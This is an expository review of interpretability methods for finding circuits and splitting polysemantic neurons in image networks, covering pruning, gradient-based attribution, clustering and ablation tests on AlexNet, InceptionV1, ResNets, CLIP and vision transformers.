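Suppose a channel responds strongly to both cats and cars. The two may share a visual property that people overlook because the objects seem so different. If so, a single computation produces both responses, and pruning could not remove one response without the other. Alternatively, the channel may combine two unrelated detectors, which pruning should be able to separate.

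To find a suitable channel, the team took the 300 strongest activations of each channel in the sparsity-trained AlexNet, no more than one per image, and looked at the whole layer's response in each case. If the 300 responses fell into distinct clusters, some images that activated the channel similarly produced different responses across the layer. This led them to conv5:9, whose strongest activations come from terrier faces and from metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

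They then pruned the network twice, once scoring the kernels only on terrier images and once only on images of metal cylinders. Each time they extracted circuits at 70 sizes, from 50% of the relevant kernels down to 0.5%. Correlation is a poor measure on a small set of images that all activate the channel strongly, so they divided the average absolute change in activation by the average original activation.

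Both sets of circuits kept responding to their own category down to small sizes. As they shrank, the circuits pruned for terriers stopped responding to metal cylinders, and those pruned for cylinders stopped responding to terriers. To compare the kernels, the team took the smallest circuit for each category that stayed within 15% of the original activations. These two circuits used largely the same kernels in the first layer, which detects simple things such as stripes, and increasingly different ones in later layers. Feature visualisation also produced clearly different images for the two circuits.

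Any two small sets of images might give somewhat different circuits, so the team ran a control. They mixed the terriers and cylinders, split the mixture randomly into halves, and pruned for each half. The two circuits preserved the responses to both halves equally well and shared most of their kernels in every layer. The separation in the main experiment therefore comes from the categories. The team repeated the analysis on conv5:161, which responds to monkey faces and written text, and separated the circuits for those as well.

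This is good evidence that some polysemantic channels combine separate computations, but it's less clear how common such channels are. The clustering step favours channels whose images the network already separates, and the training penalty may encourage separate routes by making kernels scarce. A channel picked at random from an ordinary network might not split as cleanly.

The experiment is also relevant to Żukowska and colleagues' argument that one advantage of edge-based circuits is that they can disentangle the roles of a polysemantic neuron. Conv5:9 belongs to both subcircuits, so listing it as important would not distinguish them. Hamblin and colleagues could tell them apart because they selected connections. *PURE* (2024) later used circuits to split polysemantic neurons into purer features.

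### Pieces of a circle

Channel conv4:53 in AlexNet appears to detect concentric circles, judging by its visualisation and the photographs that activate it most. Hamblin and colleagues asked whether it detects circles by combining separate arc detectors, as the curve circuits analysed by hand would suggest, and whether it needs different detectors for large and small circles.

The team drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations and recorded the channel's activation for each. Plotted against size and orientation, the activations form a mostly positive surface with regular peaks. They chose the arc at one peak and pruned the network down to a subcircuit for that single image. Then they showed the subcircuit all the other arcs.

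The subcircuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same orientation, but no longer to arcs at other orientations. A subcircuit pruned for a peak at another orientation behaved the same way. Across all layers, the two subcircuits shared less than a tenth of their combined kernels. So the channel seems to use separate sets of kernels for different orientations, and one set for arcs of different sizes at the same orientation. Unlike the terrier and cylinder circuits, the arc circuits differ even in the first layer, probably because the stripe detectors there are specific to an orientation.

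The team next replaced the arcs with right-angled corners. The activations were negative at every size and orientation, even though a corner touches the matching arc at both ends and so might activate an arc detector a little. This suggests that the channel has inhibitory parts that prevent it from responding to squares. Pruning for single corners again gave subcircuits that shared less than a tenth of their kernels.

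A subcircuit pruned for one corner also inhibits the response to corners turned by 90 degrees. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of convolution. Turning a corner by 90 degrees is equivalent to sliding one of its two lines to a new position, and a convolutional layer applies its line detectors at every position. Without this inhibition, a subcircuit with one horizontal and one vertical line detector would therefore respond to all four corners. Visualisations of these subcircuits show many shifted copies of perpendicular lines, which fits the explanation.

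The circle study has no equivalent of the random split. Scores from one image are noisier than scores from a set, so some of the difference between two subcircuits could come from the choice of image. The response is preserved across sizes, which is evidence that noise doesn't explain the whole difference, since a circuit fitted to the quirks of one drawing would probably fail on a larger or smaller arc.

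### Paths for whole classes

Earlier researchers had pruned networks down to the parts that matter for one image or one class. They mostly selected channels, and they tried to preserve the network's output, whereas Hamblin and colleagues preserve an internal feature.

*Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) attaches a "control gate" to every channel of the classifier VGG-16, a number that multiplies the channel's output. For each image, the method adjusts the gates over 30 steps to keep the network's prediction close to the original, while a penalty pushes as many gates as possible to zero. On average, 13.5% of the channels were enough to keep the same top answer. Switching off the most important 1% of these selected channels in the full network lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points, so these channels do matter. However, a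 gate can also rise above 1 and amplify its channel, so the reduced network isn't strictly part of the original.

Methods that work on whole classes have to guard against subnetworks that succeed by predicting the same class for every image. In *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020) selected filters for one class at a time, and the resulting subnetworks recognised their classes better than the full network did. But the selection used only images of the class in question, so a subnetwork that answered "panda" to every image would score perfectly on pandas.

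Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested each reduced network on images from other classes as well as its own. They used a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept about 10% of the filters in the last six convolutional layers and all the filters in earlier layers. The reduced networks accepted 98.6% of the images in their own class and 11% of all the others. If all ten classes are equally common, about half of the images that such a network accepts belong to the wrong class.

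One of these methods, from *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019), did trace connections. It starts from the neuron for the predicted class and finds the smallest set of incoming connections that supplies at least a given share of that neuron's value, such as half. It repeats this for each neuron at the other end of those connections, and so on back to the image. The connections it selects form the image's path, and combining the paths of all the training images in a class gives a path for the class. In LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the paths of two digits shared, on average, about half of their combined connections. The path for 1 was the most distinctive, and the paths for 5 and 8 were among the most similar.

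### Neurons that pruning wakes up

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, objected to finding pathways by pruning because a pruned network can give the right output by a route that the original network never used.

When a network processes a photograph of a dog, a neuron that detects fur may inhibit one that detects wheels, keeping it silent. If pruning removes the fur neuron, the wheel neuron may start to fire, and its output may happen to push the final score back towards its original value. The wheel neuron would then seem to be part of the dog pathway if we checked only the output, although it contributed nothing when the full network processed the photograph.

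To show that this can happen, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately avoids removing silent neurons. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the kept neurons had been silent in the original network. Their result for the control gates of Wang and colleagues is more informative about ordinary methods, since those gates weren't designed to fail. With the gates starting at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the kept neurons had been silent. With random starting values, the paths matched the originally active neurons much less closely, and images generated to excite them looked like noise.

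Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting neurons by their contribution in the intact network. One of their two scores is the absolute value of activation times gradient, which is essentially what ActGrad computes for kernels. ActGrad gives a kernel a score of zero on an image if its input channel is inactive or if it feeds only inactive neurons. The objection therefore barely applies to Hamblin and colleagues' use of ActGrad to choose kernels, though they acknowledge a similar worry about FORCE, which recomputes its scores on a network that pruning has already changed.

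After pruning has deleted thousands of kernels, some of them inhibitory, a channel in the remaining circuit may fire on images where it used to be silent. The correlation between the circuit's output and the original feature wouldn't reveal this. Checking for it requires comparing the activations of the intermediate channels, as well as those of the target, before and after pruning.

### What the correlation leaves out

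All three scores are linear estimates, which can be badly wrong when a program removes thousands of kernels at once. These errors affect which kernels the program picks but not the accuracy of the reported preservation, because Hamblin and colleagues measure that by running the pruned circuit. A poor ranking would produce a circuit that is larger than necessary or fails the test. A circuit of 13 kernels therefore shows that 13 can be enough, but not that they are the only suitable 13 or the best ones.

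A circuit diagram drawn from one ranking of the kernels is likely to look different under another. Kernels in some layers get systematically higher scores than kernels in others, so the team tried rescaling the scores within each layer before ranking them. With 10% of the kernels kept, the original circuits included almost every kernel in the first layer, while the rescaled ones included 35 to 60% of them. Rescaling preserved some features better and others worse.

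Correlation ignores the strength of the responses, and because Hamblin and colleagues take its absolute value, even a circuit that reversed the sign of every response would get a perfect score. As they argue, a researcher who has both sets of activations can easily recover the original ones from the circuit's, but the next layer of the network doesn't make that correction and would receive the wrong values. The test therefore covers one feature on its own and doesn't show that the model would still classify images correctly with the circuit in place.

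Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extended the method to decisions. They pruned AlexNet separately for each of its 1,000 output units, substituted the circuit's value for that unit's own, and checked whether the network still chose that category for the right images and no others. They also fitted one number per circuit to correct for an overall shift in activation. On new images the circuits scored 47.5% on average, against 52.3% for the full network. They report an average sparsity of 45.3% and don't say whether that is the share of weights kept or removed. Either way, roughly half remained, far more than the tiny fractions that sufficed for some internal channels. Most pairs of categories also had very similar circuits, so the "almost exclusive" class paths that Yu and colleagues described look like a result of their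 small dataset and focus on late layers.

### Same channel, different kernels

To test how much a channel depends on a particular circuit, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, trained AlexNet a little further to lower the scores of a channel's most important kernels while preserving the channel's visualisation and the network's accuracy. The pruning method then produced a noticeably different diagram that looked just as plausible as the first. In the 2026 journal version, Nanfack and colleagues report that the correlation between kernel scores before and after this training fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6.

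They conclude that such circuits are not unique or stable. But the extra training changed the weights, so the second diagram may correctly describe a network that now computes the channel differently. Their measurements support this reading, because circuits pruned from the altered networks preserved the channel about as well as circuits from the original, at least when they kept more than half of the kernels. The experiment shows that very different sets of kernels can support nearly the same channel, but not that the ranking was wrong about either network. An attack aimed only at the visualisations made them useless as labels but left most of the circuit's channels in place.

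Hamblin and colleagues hoped to extend their method to transformers, whose edges aren't kernels, but they tested it only on convolutional networks. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed individual weights from a trained vision transformer while keeping all of its nodes. This made the weights more modular but not the computation. The experiment pruned the whole model instead of isolating one feature, so it doesn't directly test feature-preserving pruning. It suggests, though, that deleting weights from a vision transformer won't by itself make its circuits easier to separate.

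## Scoring links between neurons with gradients

Hamblin and colleagues' pruning scores each kernel by its effect on one target channel, which may be several layers away. Two other methods score pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. *PURE* groups the images that excite a neuron according to which lower-layer neurons drove it. Cross-layer attribution builds a circuit through several layers by picking neurons that strongly influence one another. In both papers a "neuron" is usually a whole channel.

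### What the score measures

Both methods apply the activation-times-gradient score to a pair of neurons:

$$R_{i \to k} = A_i \,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in one layer and $A_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ in the next. Suppose a car neuron adds up three weighted inputs and then applies a ReLU:

| Lower neuron | Activation | Weight | Score |
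|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wheel | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fur | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The sum is 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so each gradient equals the weight and the scores add up to the car neuron's activation. Zeroing the wheel neuron lowers the activation from 3 to 0, as its score predicts, and zeroing the fur neuron raises it to 5. The scores are less reliable when several neurons are zeroed together. The window and wheel scores predict a combined drop of 5, but the ReLU keeps the activation from going below zero, so it falls by only 3.

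The score can also fail for a single neuron. Consider a unit that saturates, meaning that its output stops rising once its input is large enough:

$$A_k = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A_i)$$

This output, $A_k$, rises with $A_i$ until both reach 1, then stays at 1. If $A_i$ is 3, a small change in it doesn't affect $A_k$, so the gradient and the score are both zero. Yet setting the lower neuron's activation $A_i$ to 0 would reduce $A_k$ from 1 to 0.

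A unit of this kind needs an intermediate ReLU. InceptionV1 has these inside what papers count as a single layer, between the 1 by 1 convolutions and the larger ones. A plain ReLU neuron can saturate only at zero. If the fur neuron's activation in the table rises from 1 to 3, the sum becomes −1 and the car neuron outputs zero. All three gradients are then zero, so the fur neuron gets a score of zero on exactly those images where it fully inhibits the car neuron. Zeroing the fur neuron would reveal its effect.

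### From relevance propagation to single neurons

Layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique from 2015, passes credit backwards through a network in much the same way. It starts with a value $R_j$ at a higher neuron and divides it among the lower neurons according to what each contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ and $z_j$ is the sum of all the contributions. In the car example the contributions are 2, 3 and −2, and their sum is 3. Starting from the car neuron's own activation of 3 gives back the scores in the table. If the layers above had assigned the car neuron a relevance of 6, every share would double. Researchers have since refined the rule for different types of layer.

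Attribution methods usually produce a single heat map of the pixels that supported the network's answer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, made the backward pass conditional on a chosen hidden channel, which gives a separate map for each channel. In one of their examples, the concept "fur" mattered more than "eye" to the prediction "dog", which wasn't obvious from the ordinary map. They also point out that relevance values measure how much a channel matters but don't fully show what it detects. What a channel detects is even harder to determine when it responds to several things.

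### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

*PURE* is designed for such channels. It assumes that a polysemantic neuron is part of several circuits, one for each thing it responds to. If so, the neuron should get its input from different lower-layer neurons for different kinds of image.

The program takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most. For each image, it runs a backward pass from the neuron to the layer below, which gives a list of scores, one for each neuron in that layer. It then groups the 100 lists with k-means, which assigns each list to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats until nothing changes. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron". To assign a new image to a virtual neuron, the program computes the image's scores and finds the nearest centre.

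One neuron in ResNet-50, for instance, responds to both printed letters and orcas. The letters excite it through one group of neurons in lower layers and the orcas through another, so the clustering separates them. Saturation at zero can't interfere much here because the program uses only images that strongly activate the neuron.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They cropped each image to the part that excites the neuron and passed the crops through CLIP, which gives similar images nearby vectors. In a good split, the vectors are close together within each cluster and far apart between clusters.

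The researchers mainly compared *PURE* with a method that clusters images by the activations of all the neurons in the same layer. Hamblin and colleagues had used a similar idea to find the channel that responds to terriers and metal cylinders. *PURE* separated the crops better than activation clustering in all three networks, with two, three, four or five clusters. The researchers also clustered the crops directly with DINOv2, another large vision model, to approximate an ideal visual split. In ResNet-101, with two clusters, the gradient scores did almost as well as DINOv2.

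A neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon shows why activations do worse. Some of its top images also contain aeroplanes and others contain boats. These objects change the layer's activations, so two images can be far apart when clustered by activations even though the neuron responds to the same thing in both. The aeroplanes and boats have little effect on the gradient scores because this neuron doesn't depend on them.

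### Where the clusters can go wrong

The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, and k-means returns that many whether or not the data contains them. With two clusters, it splits a neuron with one meaning into two virtual neurons. Some neurons in ResNet-50 appear to have three meanings, and with two clusters, two of those meanings end up in the same virtual neuron.

The scores also go back only one layer. If two kinds of image use the same neurons in that layer but different ones in earlier layers, the method would miss the difference. Hamblin and colleagues' subcircuits mostly shared early kernels and diverged later, which suits a method that looks only at the layer just below, but this evidence comes from a few channels in AlexNet. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering whole circuits as future work.

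They didn't test the virtual neurons by intervention. Switching off the lower neurons that drive the orca cluster should remove the response to orcas and leave the response to letters. The only evidence is that the score lists form groups and that the images in each group look alike.

Even that evidence depends on which images CLIP rates as similar. One ResNet-50 neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method that correctly kept them together would get a lower score. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different to people or images that the model treats differently. For a circuit, it should surely be the second, which CLIP can't measure. The gradient scores also cause problems when many of the top images come from a single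 class. Photographs of lacewings, a kind of insect, have such similar scores that they form one tight cluster, and all the other images end up in the second.

### From virtual neurons to real ones

A virtual neuron is a label for a group of images, so a researcher can't switch it off. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead replaces a channel with new channels that are part of the network. Given two classes that both depend on a channel, it adds a layer with a separate channel for each class, connected to the lower channels relevant to that class. Some lower channels feed both, so adding the two outputs would count them twice. A third channel with a weight of −1 subtracts the excess, and the network's output stays the same.

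In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) object that this approach needs class labels, adds a channel nobody can interpret, and has been shown only on convolutional networks. Their method also clusters a neuron's top activations by what drove them. For a single linear step, each contribution is exactly weight times activation, so no gradient is needed. Their clustering algorithm finds the number of clusters from the data, which removes one of the problems with k-means.

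The program then divides the neuron's incoming weights among new subunits, one for each cluster. If a lower neuron matters clearly more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. If no cluster or group of clusters stands out, every subunit gets an equal share. With $K$ subunits, the new weights from lower neuron $j$ always satisfy

$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} w_j^{(c)} = W_j$$

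where $W_j$ is the original weight. For a neuron that responds to dogs and violins, a weight of 0.8 from a fur detector might go entirely to the dog subunit, while a weight of 0.6 from an unspecific detector becomes 0.3 in each. The program divides the bias in the same spirit, so the subunits add up to the neuron's original input on every image.

Bağcı and colleagues present this exactness as an advantage over sparse autoencoders, which only approximate the activations they rebuild. Exactness does help anyone who wants to edit the model. But it isn't evidence that the dog subunit represents dogs, because any division of the weights, even a random one, would add up exactly. That evidence has to come from the images that excite each subunit. On this measure, they report that their method matches or beats other methods across several models, including the vision transformer DINOv2.

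### Are neurons as mixed as they look?

These methods are useful only if many neurons each have several unrelated roles. In ResNet-50, splitting each neuron's top images into two groups made the images within each group much more alike for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that most neurons are rather monosemantic. Yet when they picked five neurons at random as examples, they judged three to be polysemantic. Five is a tiny sample, and the difference may also depend on how strictly one defines a single meaning.

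Cammarata blames architecture and weak tools for the tangled neurons of InceptionV1, and he also rejects most of the classic examples of them. One is the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now says that it responds to a V shape found in both. This case closely resembles that of the neuron for windmills and dogs' ears, and any test that relies on CLIP could get both neurons wrong in the same way.

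Cammarata also revisits the circuit that *Zoom In* presented as superposition, in which a car feature spreads over a set of dog neurons. *Zoom In* assumed that later neurons would recover the car, but Cammarata writes that nothing in the network does so, and that he never saw a second example. He retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements at sizes that differ by a factor of 300. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars of every kind, and larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, the smaller versions should instead have packed unrelated things together.

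His work on image models is the most relevant to *PURE* and cross-layer attribution; the rest concerns language models. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. The percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored, and he warns against taking them as precise. *Media Monitor* also reports scepticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

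Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave more systematic evidence, also from a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their approach is similar to *PURE*. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then cluster these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

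In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic also studied language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their work shows a distinction between what activates a neuron and what the neuron does to the output, which the clustering methods for vision models miss. One of their neurons is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". They explain that a neuron in an MLP block adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, whatever caused it to fire.

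The same holds for a convolutional channel, whose outgoing kernels don't change from image to image. If a channel has the same activation map for an orca as for printed letters, the next layer receives the same signal from it in both cases and can distinguish them only through other channels. *PURE* clusters a neuron's responses entirely by input, so two clusters show that the neuron has two sources, but not whether it has two functions in the rest of the network. Finding out would require the same analysis of the layer above.

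An objection from November 2026 is that a full circuit in a large model may contain too many neurons to read, even if each neuron has one clear function. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) for their predictions to stay almost the same. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent count for vision models.

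The case for clean neurons is stronger than it was in 2024, but for vision it still depends heavily on one informal essay about one family of networks. If anything, clean neurons would make gradient scores between neurons more useful, since a link is easier to interpret when each neuron has a single meaning. Arora and colleagues already use gradients to trace circuits through the MLP neurons of language models.

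### Choosing a circuit layer by layer

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, use these links to assemble circuits. A researcher supplies a few dozen images of a concept, such as tabby cats, picks a run of layers, and decides how many neurons to keep in each. The method, cross-layer attribution, first scores every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers:

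$$S_{m,n} = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\left( |a_m| \,\frac{\partial \lVert A_n \rVert_2}{\partial a_m} \right)$$

The average is over the example images $x$, and $a_m$ is the activation of the lower neuron. The norm $\lVert A_n \rVert_2$ reduces the higher channel's map to a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared values.

The formula takes the absolute value of the activation but not of the gradient, so a lower neuron that inhibits a higher one gets a negative score. Because the program maximizes the total scores, it selects an inhibitor only if that neuron excites enough of the others. ActGrad can select kernels that only inhibit. This matters for circuits like the curve circuit, where inhibition is part of the explanation.

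If the circuit is to have $k$ neurons in each layer, the program proceeds as follows:

1. In the lowest layer, it takes the $k$ neurons with the highest total scores to the whole of the next layer.
2. Moving up, it fills each layer with the $k$ neurons that have the highest total scores from the neurons already chosen below.
3. It sweeps back down, choosing each layer again by its total scores to the chosen neurons above, and then sweeps up once more.
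4. It repeats the sweeps until the circuit stops changing.

The sweeps correct some poor early choices, but not all. Suppose $k$ is 1, and the lower layer has neurons A and B. A's scores to the three neurons above are 4, 3 and 2, and B's are 0, 1 and 7. The program starts with A because its scores total 9, while B's total 8. It then chooses A's strongest partner, the first neuron above. Sweeping down, it finds that A is also the best source for that neuron, so it stops with a link that scores 4 and misses the one that scores 7. With more neurons per layer, the starting guess probably matters less, but the program still isn't guaranteed to find the best total.

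Rajaram and colleagues name the fixed shape of the circuit as the method's main limitation, because every layer gets the number of neurons, $k$, that the researcher asked for. The results are fairly stable as $k$ changes, though. When they increased $k$ in steps and rebuilt the circuit from scratch each time, the overlap between one circuit and the next (shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either) never fell below 0.85.

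### The car circuit again

As a first check, they ran the program on InceptionV1 with 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, keeping five neurons per layer. The result included all four channels of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had identified from the weights, along with several other channels that respond to cars.

This agreement is reassuring because one method starts from stored weights and the other from activations and gradients on photographs. It is weaker evidence about the connections, since a list of the channels that respond most to car photographs might well have contained the same four channels.

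In a second experiment, the researchers tested the circuit's causal effect. They replaced the activations along its paths with those from a random photograph of bananas, then measured how much the network's predictions for sports cars changed. The change was larger for the cross-layer circuit than for circuits chosen by weight size, by effect on the output or at random. So its neurons matter more for recognising sports cars than those that the simpler rankings find.

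### Building classes from known parts

In an ordinary classifier, nobody knows which intermediate concepts the network ought to use. Rajaram and colleagues addressed this with a dataset, CatFish, in which each class is a pair of objects. They combined ten ImageNet classes into 20 pairs, such as tabby and pyjama, and placed a small photograph of each object on a plain background. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 60,000 of these images. A network that has learned the task might detect "tabby" and "pyjama" separately and combine them.

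To find the tabby circuit, they gave the program 25 images that each contained two tabbies, and looked at the last three layers. They then removed the connections between the circuit's first two layers. To do this, they ran the network normally and saved the activations, zeroed the circuit's neurons in the lower layer, and computed the upper layer from what was left. Finally, they restored every upper-layer neuron outside the circuit to its saved value.

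The missing input then affects only the circuit's own neurons in the upper layer. If the circuit has $k$ neurons in each layer, this cuts $k^2$ connections. This tests the edges themselves, but all together, so it doesn't show which of the $k^2$ are necessary.

Cutting the tabby circuit reduced accuracy on classes that include a tabby much more than cutting the same connections among the most active neurons. Accuracy on other classes rose slightly, because the network no longer misclassified their images as tabby classes. Cutting random neurons or those with the largest weights had a negligible effect. The weight ranking's failure is weak evidence about hand reading, because researchers reading by hand look for large weights into a channel that already has a label, not for large weights in general.

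After the researchers cut the sports car circuit, the network still recognised the loafer in a picture of a sports car and a loafer. It spread its guesses about evenly over all the classes that contain a loafer. One would expect these errors if the circuit carries "sports car" and little else, and they are better evidence for this than a drop in accuracy alone, which any serious damage could cause.

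Rajaram and colleagues also built circuits for whole classes and compared them with the circuits for the parts. The circuit for tabby and pyjama consisted largely of neurons from the separate tabby and pyjama circuits, and the circuits for tabby–pyjama and tabby–joystick shared five neurons. They take this as a sign that the network composes the concept circuits directly. The overlap is weaker evidence than the result from cutting connections, because images of a tabby beside pyjamas will activate both tabby and pyjama neurons anyway, and a method that scores neurons on those images is likely to select both. The overlap doesn't show how the network combines the two into one answer.

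### Removing a text detector from CLIP

The last experiment was an attempt to protect CLIP from typographic attacks. The task was to classify a traffic light as red or green when text in the image names the other colour. CLIP was right on 3% of these images. Guessing would give about 50%, so the text almost always determined CLIP's answer.

The researchers ran cross-layer attribution on unrelated photographs with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written across them. These images contained the words but no traffic lights, so the circuit it found should be one that reads text. After they removed this circuit, accuracy on the attack images rose to 87%. This is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so CLIP was ignoring the text and using the colour of the light.

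They tried three layers of CLIP and a range of circuit sizes but don't mention using separate images to choose among these settings, so the 87% figure may be somewhat too high. They describe the intervention as minimally destructive but report accuracy only for the attack images, so it is unclear how much CLIP's ordinary performance fell, or whether removing the same number of other neurons would have helped.

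The paper says that the defence pruned "only 6% of edges in layer 3", but the algorithm it refers to removes neurons. In each layer of the circuit, the algorithm sets the circuit's neurons to zero and resets all the others to their values on a normal run. Every value in the last of these layers is therefore either zero or normal, whatever happened in the layers below. As written, the procedure gives the same output as zeroing the circuit's neurons in that last layer alone.

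The 6% figure also leaves unclear how many neurons were involved. If it counts every connection leaving the zeroed neurons, 6% of the neurons were involved. If it counts only connections between two circuit neurons in neighbouring layers, and each layer has the same share of circuit neurons, that share would be about 24%, because 0.24 squared is roughly 0.06.

The defence shows that CLIP's errors depend on a group of neurons that cross-layer attribution can find from 50 images. It gives no evidence about the connections between those neurons. The procedure from the CatFish experiments, which cuts connections and restores the other neurons, could have tested these connections, but Rajaram and colleagues report using it only on InceptionV1.

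## Building circuits layer by layer from neuron to neuron

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) silences a neuron and measures the effect on the next layer, instead of estimating that effect with a gradient score. The method starts from one image, called the query, finds the neurons that respond strongly to it, and traces connections forward through the network from each one. It returns several circuits per image, each meant to represent one thing in the picture, whereas cross-layer attribution returns a single circuit for a set of examples.

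### Following a neuron forward

The program first chooses root neurons. A neuron qualifies if the query is among the 1% of images that activate it most. Loosening the cutoff to 10% gives more circuits, but some are less related to the query.

The program then sets one root neuron $c$ to zero and recomputes the next layer. If neuron $i$ in that layer has activation $a_i$ normally and $\hat a_i$ with $c$ silenced, the Neuron Sensitivity Score of the link is

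$$S_{NS}(c \to i) = \frac{\max(0,\ a_i - \hat a_i)}{\sum_{k} \max(0,\ a_k - \hat a_k)}$$

The sum runs over all neurons in the next layer, so the score is the share of $c$'s total excitatory effect that goes to $i$.

Kwon and colleagues found that a strong effect sometimes connects neurons with apparently unrelated meanings. They therefore added a second test, the Semantic Flow Score:

$$S_{SF}(c \to i) = \frac{|T_c \cap T_i|}{|T_c|}$$

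where $T_c$ and $T_i$ are the sets of images that activate each neuron most. The program keeps a link if both scores are high enough. For sensitivity, it uses a statistical method that models the upper tail of the scores and picks out exceptionally large ones. For semantic flow, the threshold is the average score in the next layer. Every newly linked neuron then becomes a source in turn, and the program continues until no link passes both tests.

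As a made-up example, suppose the query shows a car and the root neuron detects wheels:

| Next-layer neuron | Normal activation | Wheel neuron silenced | Sensitivity | Shared top images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Bicycle | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Clock | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Fur | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The three drops are 3, 1 and 1, so the car neuron accounts for 3/5 of the total. With thresholds of 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.1 for semantic flow, the program links the wheel neuron to the car and bicycle neurons. The clock neuron falls below the semantic flow threshold, perhaps because it responds to any round outline. Next, the program would silence the car neuron and measure the effect on the layer after it.

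### What the two tests leave out

Silencing the wheel neuron raises the fur neuron's activation, which means the wheel neuron inhibits it. The score sets every such rise to zero, so these circuits contain no inhibition. They could not show, for instance, how the curve detectors in InceptionV1 avoid responding to curves that face the wrong way.

The semantic test favours links between neurons that respond to the same pictures, but networks also build new features by combining different ones. For example, a curve detector adds up the outputs of line detectors, and the photographs that most excite a line detector may not contain curves. A link between the two could therefore fail the test despite having high sensitivity.

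In the surviving circuits, the concept tends to narrow from layer to layer. For a photograph of a peacock, a circuit in ResNet-50 starts with broad blue tones, moves to blue scales and textured surfaces, and ends with blue patterns on decorative objects. In a vision transformer, a circuit for a cauliflower goes from round things such as balls, flowers and hot air balloons to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes. The algorithm compares each neuron only with the one before it, so the concept can drift over several layers.

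Some links may involve little computation. In ResNet-50, the program treats the output of each residual block as a layer. Each block passes its input through three convolutions and, in most cases, adds the result to the unchanged input. Silencing a channel therefore removes it from that sum, which usually lowers the activation of the same-numbered channel in the next block's output even if the convolutions don't use the silenced channel.

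The program can also look for circuits that several images share. It found a radiating pattern common to a daisy and a peacock, and a wheel circuit common to tanks, minibuses and moving vans. Methods that start from a class score would have difficulty finding these circuits, because no single class contains all the images.

### Removing the circuits

To test whether the circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues set all of their neurons to zero and recorded the logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts scores into probabilities. For comparison, they silenced the same number of neurons at random, and the same number from outside the circuits. The results are averages over 100 ImageNet images:

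| Network | Intact | Random neurons removed | Outside neurons removed | Circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 16.12 | 6.41 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 14.58 | 6.18 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 19.93 | 12.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 15.88 | 12.95 |

For transformers they measured accuracy, because layer normalisation can hide changes in the logits. Removing the circuits lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 58.5% in ViT-B/32, from 81.9% to 36.9% in a Swin Transformer, and from 62.2% to 23.8% in CLIP. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

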